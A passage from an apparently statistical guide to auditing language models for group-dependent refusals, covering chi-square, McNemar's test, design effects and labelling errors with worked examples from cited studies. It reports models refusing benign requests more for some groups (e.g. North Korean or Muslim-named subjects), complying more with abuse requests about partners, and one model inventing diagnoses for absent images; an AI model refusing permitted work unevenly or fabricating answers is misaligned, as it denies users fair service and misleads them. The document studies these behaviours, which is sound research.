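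If so, the religion tests count one group twice. The duplicate row would probably raise chi-square, because Jews were the most protected religious group on average and a second row with a similar refusal rate would add another large deviation. Every religion result would still be significant without it, since the smallest chi-square of the four is 317, about ten times the critical value of 31.4 for 20 degrees of freedom. Using ten groups instead of eleven in the formula for V, with the same chi-square, would raise V by about 0.01.

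The other attributes pass the same check. Their prompt counts divide evenly by 5 for gender and sexual orientation and by 21 for nationality.

### GPT-4o and gender

Khorramrouz and Levy give the only nonsignificant result a p-value of 0.087 in the text of the 2025 version and 0.209 in its appendix. The appendix value is consistent with the rest of its row, because a chi-square of 10.87 with 8 degrees of freedom gives 0.209.

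A p-value of 0.087 would require a chi-square of about 13.8 with the same degrees of freedom. The value in the text may instead come from a table with two outcomes, such as refusals and everything else, which would have 4 degrees of freedom and need a chi-square of 8.1. This would be compatible with the appendix, since merging two columns can lower chi-square but never raise it. Either way, the result is not significant at the 0.05 level.

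A larger audit might have made it significant. If the observed proportions stayed the same, the number of templates needed to reach the critical value of 15.51 would be

800 × 15.51 / 10.87 ≈ 1,140

This is too optimistic, because it assumes that the whole of the observed chi-square would grow. Chance alone contributes 8 on average, however many templates there are. Only the remaining 2.87 would grow, and it would have to reach 7.51:

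800 × (15.51 − 8) / (10.87 − 8) ≈ 2,100

With 2,100 templates, the average chi-square would equal the critical value, so the chance of a significant result would still be slightly less than half. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 4,200 templates. All these numbers hold only if the small excess over 8 is real. If GPT-4o treated the genders identically, about one audit in five would still produce a chi-square of 10.87 or more, and no number of templates would reliably produce a significant result.

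Khorramrouz and Levy view gender in GPT-4o as an exception, and the confidence interval supports this better than the nonsignificant test does. The interval's upper limit is a V of about 0.05, whereas the interval for Gemini with the filter off starts at 0.17 and Llama's starts at 0.31. GPT-4o's responses therefore varied much less by gender than those of the other models.

The refusal-length data help convert that upper limit into percentage points. GPT-4o refused 644 of the 800 templates for all five genders, so its refusal rate was at least 80.5 percent for each. At an overall rate of 80.5 percent, a V of 0.05 would mean the rate for one gender differed from the other four by about 7 points. If the overall rate was higher, the gap would be smaller. The audit can't rule out a gap of a few points, which might still matter to someone who wants the model to protect every gender equally.

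GPT-4o was less consistent when the target was a sexual orientation. It refused only 407 of the same 800 templates for all five orientations, and at least partly complied with the other 393 for one or more groups. V was still only 0.12, perhaps because many of those templates drew similar responses for every orientation.

### Which results look substantial

Twelve of the 16 results, those with a V of at least 0.16, look substantial. The clearest are Llama's for gender and religion and Gemini's for gender with the filter on, because their entire intervals lie above 0.21, Cohen's threshold for a medium effect. Even a V of 0.16 could mean a serious disparity. If one sexual orientation accounted for all of Gemini's 0.16 with the filter on, and the overall refusal rate was 86 percent, the gap would be about 20 percentage points.

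Three significant results are harder to interpret: GPT-4o's for sexual orientation, and Gemini's for religion and sexual orientation with the filter off. Their V values run from 0.10 to 0.13. Chance probably doesn't explain them, but effects of this size could come largely from how often the models added disclaimers, and the classifier often confused partial refusals with compliance. If the two sexual orientation results came from outright refusals for one orientation, the gaps would be about 12 points for Gemini and 15 for GPT-4o. Telling these cases apart would require the refusal rates for each group.

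For GPT-4o and gender, there is no good evidence of a difference, and any difference is probably small.

More recent models may treat groups differently, and other attributes may matter more. Al Hasan and Biswas, who used a different design and different prompts, found the largest gap in protection for people with mental disabilities, a group outside these four attributes. Airavata, a small Indian model, complied with 8.99 percent of harmful prompts about this group, the highest rate for any group across their 21 models.

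## When the same prompts are reused

The chi-square test of independence assumes that each response is independent of the others, but most refusal audits reuse prompts, which makes the responses related. Khorramrouz and Levy gave the same 800 templates to every group, and *VISTA* ran each prompt 10 times. Reusing prompts across groups usually makes the test more likely to miss a real difference, while repeating a prompt within a group makes it more likely to report a difference that doesn't exist.

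### Matched prompts and McNemar's test

Suppose an auditor fills 800 templates with the names of two groups, A and B, and sends each prompt once. Because the prompts are matched, the auditor can sort the templates by what happened to both versions:

| | Refused for B | Answered for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused for A | 600 | 30 | 630 |
| Answered for A | 10 | 160 | 170 |
| Total | 610 | 190 | 800 |

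The refusal rates are 78.75 percent for A (630 of 800) and 76.25 percent for B (610 of 800). The ordinary test uses only these totals and gives a chi-square of 1.43 and a p-value of 0.23.

The ordinary chi-square test allows for the possibility that group A happened to get harder prompts than group B, but here both groups got the same prompts. If the two responses to each template were unrelated, a model that refuses 77.5 percent of prompts would refuse one group and not the other on about 2 × 0.775 × 0.225 × 800 = 279 templates. It did so on only 40, so there is much less noise than the test assumes.

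McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only those 40 templates, called discordant pairs. If the model treats the groups alike, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b templates refused only for A and c refused only for B, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

with 1 degree of freedom. Here it is 20² ÷ 40 = 10, which gives a p-value of 0.002.

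Matching reduces the uncertainty about the gap. The gap is 2.5 percentage points in both analyses, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 6.6 points if the auditor ignores the matching and from 1.0 to 4.0 points if the auditor accounts for it. The ratio of discordant pairs, 30 to 10, gives a matched odds ratio of 3, but the risk ratio is only 1.03.

With few discordant pairs, the chi-square approximation is poor however many templates the auditor used. An exact version calculates the coin-toss probability directly, but it is conservative. With five discordant pairs, its p-value can't fall below 0.06 even if all five go the same way. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake compared several versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) and preferred either the ordinary McNemar formula or a "mid-p" version, which counts half the probability of the observed split.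 If 9 pairs go one way and 2 the other, the p-value is 0.065 with the exact version, 0.039 with mid-p and 0.035 with the ordinary formula.

Lyu and colleagues used McNemar's test in the second stage of their audit of requests to justify digital abuse. They sent each chatbot 300 matched pairs of prompts that differed only in the description of the victim. One version described an intimate partner, such as "my wife" or "my girlfriend of ten years", and the other described someone less close, such as "a stranger" or "an acquaintance from work". ChatGPT 5.2 complied 4.4 times as often with the intimate version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 10.8 times as often.

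They report that the differences were highly unlikely under chance, but they don't give the numbers of discordant pairs. The ratios still set a minimum for the test statistic. The smallest whole numbers whose ratio rounds to 10.8 are 43 and 4. If those were the counts, and Claude never complied with both versions of a pair, chi-square would be 39² ÷ 47 = 32. Any other possibility gives a larger value. For ChatGPT, the smallest counts are 22 and 5, and the minimum is 10.7 (p = 0.001). These minimums assume that the pairs are independent, but the 300 pairs cover at most 64 combinations of abusive behaviour, consent history and victim's resistance, so many are rewordings of one another.

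Lyu and colleagues chose more pairs from the scenarios where the chatbots had complied in the first stage. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because McNemar's test ignores pairs with the same outcome. This defends the p-value well, especially since they tested the pairs with fresh responses. It doesn't make the ratios representative, and they describe them as specific to this sample. In the balanced first stage, comparing the two committed relationships with strangers gives ratios of 5.0 for ChatGPT and 21.5 for Claude. Claude's ratio depends on a single response, because Claude complied only once when the victim was a stranger.

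### More than two groups or outcomes

Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to k groups. Let Gⱼ be the number of templates refused for group j, Ḡ the average of these numbers, and Tᵢ the number of groups for which the model refused template i. Then

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(Gⱼ − Ḡ)² / Σ Tᵢ(k − Tᵢ)

If the groups don't differ, Q follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. A template that the model refused for every group, or for none, adds zero to the denominator and doesn't affect the result.

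Suppose the three-group audit with refusal rates of 70, 80 and 90 percent used the same 100 templates for every group. The model refused 70 templates for all three groups, 10 for B and C only, 10 for C only, and 10 for none of them. The squared deviations of the groups' refusal counts from their mean sum to 200, and each of the 20 templates with mixed results adds 2 to the denominator. Cochran's Q is therefore 6 × 200 ÷ 40 = 30, compared with an ordinary chi-square of 12.5.

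If the auditor also counts partial refusals, the Stuart–Maxwell test compares all three outcomes between two groups. For more groups, the generalized Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test uses a separate table for each template and combines the results. With k groups and c outcomes, it has (k − 1) × (c − 1) degrees of freedom, and with two outcomes it gives the same result as Cochran's Q. Khorramrouz and Levy's ordinary tests don't account for the matching, so GPT-4o's nonsignificant result for gender might be significant with the generalized test.

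Mixed logistic regression is more flexible, because it can also adjust for the topic of a prompt or other features. It models the log-odds of refusal as

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + β(group) + u(template)

where u is a random quantity that makes some templates harder than others. Haq and Saldías fitted a model of this kind to 13,206 responses from Gemma 3, with one response to each prompt under each of six conditions. Three conditions stated the user's identity (Black, White or Singaporean). The others gave no identity and phrased the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

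The variance of u was 100.4. In logistic regression, the remaining randomness has a variance of π²/3 = 3.29, so differences between prompts accounted for 100.4 ÷ 103.7 = 97 percent of the total variance. For almost every prompt, Gemma's estimated refusal rate is therefore close to either 0 or 100 percent.

Odds ratios from such a model can look alarming even when most refusal probabilities change little. For prompts about gender, the odds of refusal were 8.0 times as high when the user was Black as when the user was White, but only 1.7 times as high without the prompt term. The larger ratio describes the change for a single prompt. An eightfold increase in odds would raise a refusal probability of 50 percent to 89 percent, but a probability of 0.01 percent only to 0.08 percent, and most prompts have refusal probabilities near 0 or 100 percent.

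In their conclusion, Haq and Saldías describe a 400 percent increase in the odds of refusal for Black users. This figure probably comes from a simpler version of the model, which has an odds ratio of 4.19 (a 319 percent increase). The refusal rate itself was 40 percent higher for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White.

### Testing only the prompts with mixed outcomes

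Haq and Saldías also ran a simpler test on the 706 unique prompts that Gemma refused under some of the six conditions but not others. The 4,248 responses to these prompts work out to 708 per condition, probably because a few prompts appear twice. The researchers used an ordinary two-proportion test to compare refusal rates between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White, and reported z = 11.32, which corresponds to a chi-square of 128.

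The published totals and z values are enough to reconstruct both comparisons. These figures fit only if Gemma refused 8 prompts under all six conditions and never refused 1,485 others.

| Prompts included | Refused, Black user | Refused, White user | Gap | Ordinary χ² | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,201 | 637 (28.9%) | 455 (20.7%) | 8.3 points | 40 | 97 to 182 |
| 708 with mixed outcomes | 629 (88.8%) | 447 (63.1%) | 25.7 points | 128 | 97 to 182 |

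Selecting the subset triples the gap without adding any evidence. In both rows, Gemma refused 182 more prompts for Black users. The subset leaves out 1,493 prompts on which the two users got the same outcome, so the same difference of 182 is a larger share of the remaining prompts.

The gap in the subset also depends on which conditions the auditor includes. If Haq and Saldías had tested only the stated Black and White identities, the mixed prompts would be the discordant pairs. The totals imply between 182 and 340 of these, so the gap would have been between 54 and 100 points. Only the 8.3-point gap describes how often a Black user would get an extra refusal on prompts like these. It is also close to the 7.5 points that Haq and Saldías estimated with their regression.

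Removing prompts with the same outcome for every group doesn't affect McNemar's test, which ignores them. The table gives a range because the number of discordant pairs is unknown, but even the lowest value is far above the critical value of 3.84. The evidence for a difference is therefore stronger than the ordinary test on all the prompts suggests.

The ordinary test on the subset gives a value within that range, but the method isn't safe in general. If an auditor comparing two groups keeps only the discordant pairs and runs the ordinary test, the chi-square statistic is exactly twice McNemar's. A model that treated the groups alike would then produce a significant result about 17 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

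Haq and Saldías argue that identity most likely caused the mixed outcomes, since the content of each prompt stayed the same. But a model can also give mixed outcomes when an identical prompt is repeated. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models several times each. With the usual randomness in word choice, the same version of Gemma changed its outcome at least once in five attempts on 12.6 percent of prompts. Randomness can explain why some prompts have mixed outcomes, but it can't easily explain why so many more of the refusals went to Black users.

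### Several responses to one prompt

Repeated responses cause the opposite problem. If a model refuses a prompt 20 times out of 20, the last 19 refusals show that the model is consistent on that prompt but add little information about other prompts.

The design effect measures how much this matters. Code each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, so that a response has variance p(1 − p). Suppose the auditor collects m responses to each prompt, and any two responses to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ × p(1 − p):

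m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent responses, the variance would be m × p(1 − p). The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

It ranges from 1, when the responses are unrelated, to m, when every repeat has the same outcome.

With 20 responses per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. If an audit uses 100 prompts for a group, its 2,000 responses carry about as much information as 190 independent ones. More repeats per prompt could raise that number to at most 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200. If each group has its own prompts, an ordinary chi-square of 30 falls to 30 ÷ 10.5 = 2.9. With 1 degree of freedom, the p-value rises from about 0.00000004 to 0.09.

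A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Larsen used five random seeds (the numbers that start a model's random choices) at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the word choice is). The stability scores for a small Llama 3.1 model imply that ρ was at least about 0.55 at a temperature of 1, so five responses gave at most as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

A temperature of zero removes this randomness, so repeats should be identical, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. Llama's responses were identical across all five seeds for 73.4 percent of prompts, and a Qwen model's for only 17.6 percent. The outcome changed much less often than the text. For Llama, one response matched the majority of the five 98.7 percent of the time at temperature zero, compared with 90.3 percent at a temperature of 1. The stability scores imply that ρ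 was at least about 0.9 at temperature zero, so five responses gave at most as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Some of the remaining variation arose because the language model that labelled the responses sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

Chatbots can be just as consistent at their default settings. Lyu and colleagues took the prompts that had produced usable text and sent them again in new conversations on the same day. Claude complied again with 52 of 54, and ChatGPT with 137 of 142. Given how rarely they complied overall, both results imply a ρ of about 0.96, so a second run of that audit would have added almost no information.

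Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's probability of answering correctly varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, enough repeats reveal each probability, leaving only the variance between questions, which is 1/12. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions rises to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce it.

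### Correcting the test

The auditor can't always divide chi-square by a single design effect, because responses about one group may be more consistent than those about another. J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott developed a correction for this in survey data in the 1980s. In its simplest form, the auditor estimates a design effect for each group, averages them (with weights if the groups differ in size) and divides chi-square by the average. If the three-group audit had separate prompts for each group and design effects of 2, 3 and 4, its chi-square would fall from 12.5 to 4.2 and the p-value would rise from 0.002 to 0.12. A second version of the correction also reduces the degrees of freedom when the design effects differ a lot.

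An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can still check the worst case, because the design effect can't exceed m when every prompt has the same number of responses. Lyu and colleagues' first stage used five wordings of each scenario, which they counted as separate prompts. For Claude's compliance across five relationships, dividing the chi-square of 52.2 by 5 gives 10.4. This is still above the critical value of 9.49, although the approximation is rough with so few effective responses.

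Responses can share a picture as well as a prompt. In *VISTA*, an ordinary test of Qwen2-VL's refusals for Asian and Black people gives a chi-square of 48. Adjusting for the 10 runs of each picture and prompt would reduce it to 8.8 if ρ were 0.5. But each picture also appeared with 10 prompts, so 100 responses share each picture. Even a correlation of 0.1 among those 100 would give a design effect of 10.9 and a chi-square of 4.4, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10 pairs of groups. The result with real photographs is therefore better evidence than more runs with the same pictures would be.

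This kind of error is common outside refusal audits too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. An error of that size would make chi-square about 3 to 6 times too large. To avoid it, the researchers resample whole questions with all their paraphrases when they calculate uncertainty.

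When every group gets the same prompts and each prompt is repeated, much of the variation between prompts cancels in the comparison, so the chi-square should not be divided by 10.5. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and changing the group has no effect on any prompt's refusal rate. The variance of the gap is then 1 − ρ = 0.5 times what the ordinary test assumes, so a chi-square of 30 should become about 60. Dividing by 10.5, which would reduce it to 2.9, is correct only if each group has separate prompts.

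The auditor can avoid estimating ρ by calculating, for each prompt, the share of responses refused for group A minus the share refused for group B. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining paired comparisons with averages over repeated answers can detect differences several times smaller. The Python library *evalci* (2026) is designed for paired questions and repeated responses.

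### These templates or prompts in general

An auditor needs one test to find out whether a model treats two groups differently on a particular set of templates, and another to find out whether it does so on prompts of that kind in general.

An audit might use 40 templates and collect 50 responses per template for each group. Suppose the model always refuses 20 templates and always answers 18 for both groups. On the remaining two, it always refuses for group A and always answers for group B. The refusal rates are then 55 and 50 percent, and the ordinary test gives a chi-square of 10.0 (p = 0.002). McNemar's test on pairs of responses would give 100.

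The gap of 5 points is certain for these 40 templates, but it comes from only two of them. If the groups were treated alike across prompts in general, two templates that showed a difference would favour the same group half the time, so the exact p-value is 0.5. The method based on one difference per template gives a 95 percent interval from −1.8 to 11.8 points.

The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this issue in 1973 about experiments on language. Researchers tested many people on a small set of words and drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics accounted for the sampling of people but not of words, so a result could depend on a few unusual words. Clark argued that researchers should treat the words as a random sample too.

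Miller applies similar reasoning to language models by treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population. If the sample includes groups of related questions, the standard error has to account for the grouping. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, which is a design effect of 9.3. In a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in 10 languages, the design effect was 3.5.

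A refusal audit that makes claims about prompts in general has to allow for the group affecting some templates more than others. McNemar's test does this if the auditor sends each prompt once and the templates are independent. If the auditor collects repeated responses, a mixed logistic regression needs two random terms for each template, one for its baseline refusal rate and one for its group effect. A model with only the first term assumes that the group shifts the log-odds of refusal by the same amount for every template.

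Even different prompts may not be independent. Haq and Saldías took their prompts from Wikipedia sentences and treated each as separate, yet their four examples of prompts with mixed outcomes are all about anarchism. If Gemma responds similarly to all sentences on that topic, a hundred of them may provide only as much information as a few independent prompts, and the auditor should resample whole topics.

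Auditors often choose templates for convenience but treat them as a random sample. A test on templates chosen this way supports a claim about similar prompts, not about everything users might ask.

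## Whether the difference comes from the group, the wording or the labels

Neither a small p-value nor a large effect size identifies the cause of a difference in refusal rates. The model may be responding to the group, but labelling errors, a different mix of prompts, something else that the group's name implies, or a single word elsewhere in the prompt can produce the same numbers. Sending more prompts reduces the noise but doesn't shrink a difference produced by these other causes, so that difference becomes more statistically significant.

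### Labelling errors

Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of requests about each of two groups, A and B, and an auditor sends 10,000 prompts for each. The model answers the other 2,000 prompts in each group. The labelling software marks every refusal correctly, but it also marks 2 percent of the answers about group A and 10 percent of the answers about group B as refusals. The auditor therefore counts 8,040 refusals for A and 8,200 for B. Chi-square is 8.4 and the p-value is 0.004, although the model refuses requests about both groups at the same rate.

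The software labels 98.8 percent of the responses correctly, so a check of its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Its errors create a false gap of 1.6 percentage points at any sample size. With 1,000 prompts per group, the test would give a significant result in about 15 percent of audits, compared with 5 percent if the labels were accurate. With 10,000 prompts per group the figure is 83 percent, and with 100,000 a significant result is practically certain.

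The size of the false gap follows from a simple formula. Let p be a group's true refusal rate, α the share of its answers that the software marks as refusals, and β the share of its refusals that the software marks as answers. The measured refusal rate is

(1 − β) × p + α × (1 − p)

which differs from the true rate by α(1 − p) − βp. The error in a measured gap is one group's value of that expression minus the other's, as Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, explains. Group A's rate is too high by 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4 percentage points and group B's by 0.10 × 0.2 = 2 points, which leaves a false gap of 1.6.

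If the labeling error rates α and β are the same for both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β. Equal error rates therefore shrink a real gap but can't create one. Unequal rates can create a gap, hide one or reverse its direction.

Crayton measured this effect in an experiment on false claims. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer flagged replies for unsupported claims. In a check of 288 replies against another language model's labels, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. But the scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 acceptable replies (2.6 percent) under one type of prompt and 7 of 21 (33.3 percent) under another. Both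 percentages are imprecise because they come from so few replies.

A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. With the scorer's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher after a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral one. With the other model's labels, the gap was only 2.3 points, and its interval included zero. Two other comparisons kept the same direction with both sets of labels. The smaller gap may also be wrong, because the reference labels came from language models rather than people.

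Few refusal audits provide enough information to rule out unequal errors. Khorramrouz and Levy report F1 scores of about 98 percent for refusals and 52 to 58 percent for partial refusals and compliance. They don't give scores by group, and they checked only 500 responses for an audit with 41 groups. Their published scores are enough to work out how many responses received each label:

| Label | Classifier | First annotator | Second annotator |
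|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 433 | 421 | 427 |
| Partial refusal | 48 | 25 | 27 |
| Compliance | 19 | 54 | 46 |

The annotators found more than twice as many compliant responses as the classifier did. The classifier had labelled most of the ones it missed as partial refusals. Its F1 score for refusals was 98 percent, but its false-positive rate (α) was still fairly high. Of the 79 responses the first annotator considered non-refusals, the classifier marked 13 (16 percent) as refusals. For the second annotator, it was 10 of 73 (14 percent).

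If α were 5 percent for one group and 25 percent for another, and the true refusal rate were 84 percent for both, the false gap would be about 3 percentage points. With 800 templates, a single gender would need to differ by about 5 points for the result to be significant. Mislabelled refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the larger effects in that audit. The classifier is much less reliable at telling the other two outcomes apart, but testing refusals against everything else would avoid that problem. Because each model labelled some of its own responses, comparing two models also partly compares two classifiers.

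Labelling errors can also hide a disparity. Kashif and colleagues' second set of prompts asked what action to take in situations such as a request for housing assistance. Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. The software identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", but the original search pattern missed 20 refusals of North Korean prompts because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Without a fix, the counts would have been 38 and 33 and the ratio 1.15. Chi-square would have been 0.9 instead of 28.4, and the p-value 0.35 instead of less than 0.0001.

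In the first set of prompts, the search produced four false positives, responses that contained a refusal phrase but gave a real answer, and all four were about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues found them by reading every flagged response in that set.

An auditor who knows α and β can solve the formula for the true refusal rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for labels from language models:

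p = (measured rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

In the invented audit, the correction gives (0.804 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.80 for group A and (0.820 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.80 for group B. It works only with a separate error rate for each group. If the auditor used the average α of 6 percent for both, the corrected rates would be 79.1 and 80.9 percent, and the false gap would be slightly larger than in the uncorrected rates.

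Estimating separate error rates takes many hand-checked labels. Crayton tried the correction with 48 checked replies per type of prompt. The correction reduced one gap from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, is too wide to be useful. Crayton recommends checking labels on matched cases from the two conditions a study compares. Haq and Saldías checked their refusal detector against 504 human labels, which they balanced by model, topic and predicted label but not by the user's stated identity. The check therefore can't show whether errors were more common for Black or White users.

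Another check is whether a gap between groups depends on what counts as a refusal. In *VISTA*, Qwen2-VL's refusals were mostly disclaimers about judging people by appearance, while Phi-3.5-Vision more often declined outright. Both models' gaps persisted for all three types of refusal, so the definition doesn't explain them.

Refusals are at least easier to label than harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models label the responses in their audit. The two sets of refusal rates for benign prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but the correlation for harmful compliance was 0.356. Llama 3.1's harmful compliance rate was 0.11 percent under one labeller and 1.12 percent under the other. The strong agreement about refusals across models is reassuring, but both labellers could still make more mistakes on one group than on another.

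### A different mix of prompts

An auditor who takes prompts from an existing dataset, rather than filling in templates, usually has different prompts for each group. Suppose 60 percent of group A's prompts are toxic and 40 percent of group B's are. The model ignores the group and refuses 90 percent of toxic prompts and 10 percent of benign ones:

| Prompts | Group A refused | Group B refused |
|---|---|---|
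| Toxic | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Benign | 40 of 400 (10%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| All | 580 of 1,000 (58%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

The bottom row gives a chi-square of 51 and a p-value below one in a trillion, but the 16-point gap comes entirely from the mix of prompts.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test removes this effect by comparing the groups within each type of prompt, or stratum. For each stratum, the auditor takes group A's observed refusals (O) and the number expected from that stratum's own totals (E). The statistic is

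χ² = [Σ(O − E)]² / Σ Var

with 1 degree of freedom. Here Var is the variance of O by chance. It equals n₁n₂m₁m₂ / [N²(N − 1)] for a stratum with n₁ and n₂ prompts for the two groups, m₁ refusals, m₂ answers and N responses in total. In the example, the expected numbers are 600 × 900 ÷ 1,000 = 540 for toxic prompts and 400 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 40 for benign ones. Both match the observed numbers, so the statistic is zero. With one stratum per template, this is the test for matched prompts described earlier.

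The stratified test adds the deviations from each stratum before squaring them, so small differences in the same direction accumulate, but a difference in only one stratum gets diluted. If the model refused 60 of group A's 400 benign prompts instead of 40, the benign prompts alone would give a chi-square of 5.7 (p = 0.02), but the stratified test would give 3.1 (p = 0.08).

The stratified test can miss differences in opposite directions because they cancel. Suppose the model refuses benign prompts about group A more often than those about other groups, but refuses toxic prompts about group A less often. Both differences harm group A, because people can't discuss it freely and the model writes more abuse about it. The test could still give a value near zero, so an auditor should also report each stratum separately.

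Al Hasan and Biswas use a related adjustment in their audit of 7.1 million responses. For each group, they calculate what the refusal rate would be if the group had the same share of toxic prompts as the whole dataset:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on toxic prompts × overall toxic share) + (refusal rate on benign prompts × overall benign share)

In the example above, half of all prompts are toxic, so the adjusted rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 percent for both groups. Subtracting the adjusted rate from the observed rate gives Δ, which is +8 percentage points for group A and −8 for group B.

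They calculated Δ for 13 groups in ToxiGen, a dataset of about 251,000 machine-generated statements, half of them toxic. The values are small. The text gives maximums of 1.16 points for Llama 3 and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model, but the ToxiGen results table shows nothing above 0.88 for Teuken.

The caption of that table describes a positive Δ as over-protection of a group and a negative one as under-protection. That reading is mistaken, because the adjusted rate already uses the group's own refusal rates. Rearranging the formula shows what Δ measures:

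Δ = (group's toxic share − overall toxic share) × (refusal rate on toxic prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts)

A group with an average mix of prompts has a Δ of zero, no matter how often the model refuses prompts about it. For Llama 3.1, Δ is −0.53 for Jewish people, yet the model refused benign prompts about them more often than benign prompts about any other group. An auditor should compare the groups' adjusted rates to find out whether a model treats groups differently.

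The toxicity mix can't explain that high refusal rate for Jewish people, since it was calculated only from benign prompts. But dividing prompts into toxic and benign is a coarse adjustment. ToxiGen has different statements about each group, and the benign ones about Jewish people may be closer to toxic than those about other groups. Matched prompts would rule this out.

Matching works only if every group keeps the same prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to judge applications identical except for the applicant's name. They reran some of the hiring applications with reworded instructions, which seemed to have an effect of −0.32 points on a five-point rating scale for Black applicants. In that subset, however, the Black and White names appeared on different applications. Those with Black names had averaged 2.96 points with the original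 wording, and the others 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the names on shared applications, the effect was −0.01.

### What else the group's name means

Even with accurate labels and matched prompts, a group's name can convey more than group membership. Kashif and colleagues note that their North Korean prompts may have triggered refusals related to the international sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself. An auditor could test this by adding other nationalities. If sanctions are the reason, the model should also refuse more often when the person is Iranian, but not when the person is from an unsanctioned country that is equally unfamiliar to most Americans.

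This explanation wouldn't make the refusals reasonable. The prompts concerned topics such as childcare and counselling, which have little to do with sanctions, and the people in them were treated differently whatever the reason. The cause mainly affects the remedy, since narrowing an overbroad rule takes different work from removing a prejudice.

Personal names are even harder to interpret. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that the names in their audit suggest social class as well as race, and their design can't separate the two. When Llama 2 refused to complete a sentence about Mohammed but not one about John, it may have been responding to religion, ethnicity or presumed country of origin. Using several names or terms for each group helps show whether one word is responsible. Khorramrouz and Levy replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people" and found no significant difference, which suggests the high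 refusal rate doesn't depend on the word "Jews".

If an auditor decides that sanctions are a legitimate reason to refuse some requests, the audit should allow for them. To do that, the auditor has to decide what a fair model would do, and leaving something out causes more false alarms as the audit grows. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated cities in which an automated system makes decisions about residents, as a lender might. The system was designed to be fair, with outcomes that depended on each resident's merit and on regional conditions that had nothing to do with the protected group. In any one city, though, those conditions could by chance be worse where more of the protected group lived.

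The simulated audits compared each city with a model of what a fair city would look like. They were designed to flag about 5 percent of fair cities by mistake:

| What the model of a fair city included | Fair cities flagged, 400 residents | 800 residents | 1,600 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit only | 11.0% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Merit and approximate regional conditions | 5.0% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
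| Merit and exact regional conditions | 4.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Random noise shrinks as a city gets more residents, but the accidental overlap between regional conditions and the protected group doesn't. A larger audit is therefore more likely to flag the overlap as unfairness. With 1,600 residents, even the approximate model, which was adequate for 400, flagged twice as many fair cities as intended.

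An audit can also control for too much. As Jafta and colleagues let the model include finer regional variation, the share of unfair cities detected fell from 46.6 to 30.0 and then to 14.6 percent. The protected group's location is a regional pattern, so a flexible enough model treats discrimination as a regional condition. An auditor of refusals could make the same error by accepting every refusal that cites a safety concern, including Llama 2's refusal of the sentence about Mohammed.

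### Wording and choice of model

Whether a disparity appears may depend on the wording. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three models to diagnose medical images that were never attached. The correct response is to give no diagnosis, which Vohra counts as a refusal. Twelve versions of the prompt described the user with different combinations of age, sex and race, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", and a thirteenth had no description. Each model received every version 100 times for each type of image.

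For Claude Opus 4.7 and a picture of a "skin mole", Cramér's V was 0.92, close to its maximum of 1. Almost all of that came from one group, the 65-year-old white man. Of the 103 diagnoses Claude invented, 94 were melanoma diagnoses for him. Without that group, V would be 0.18.

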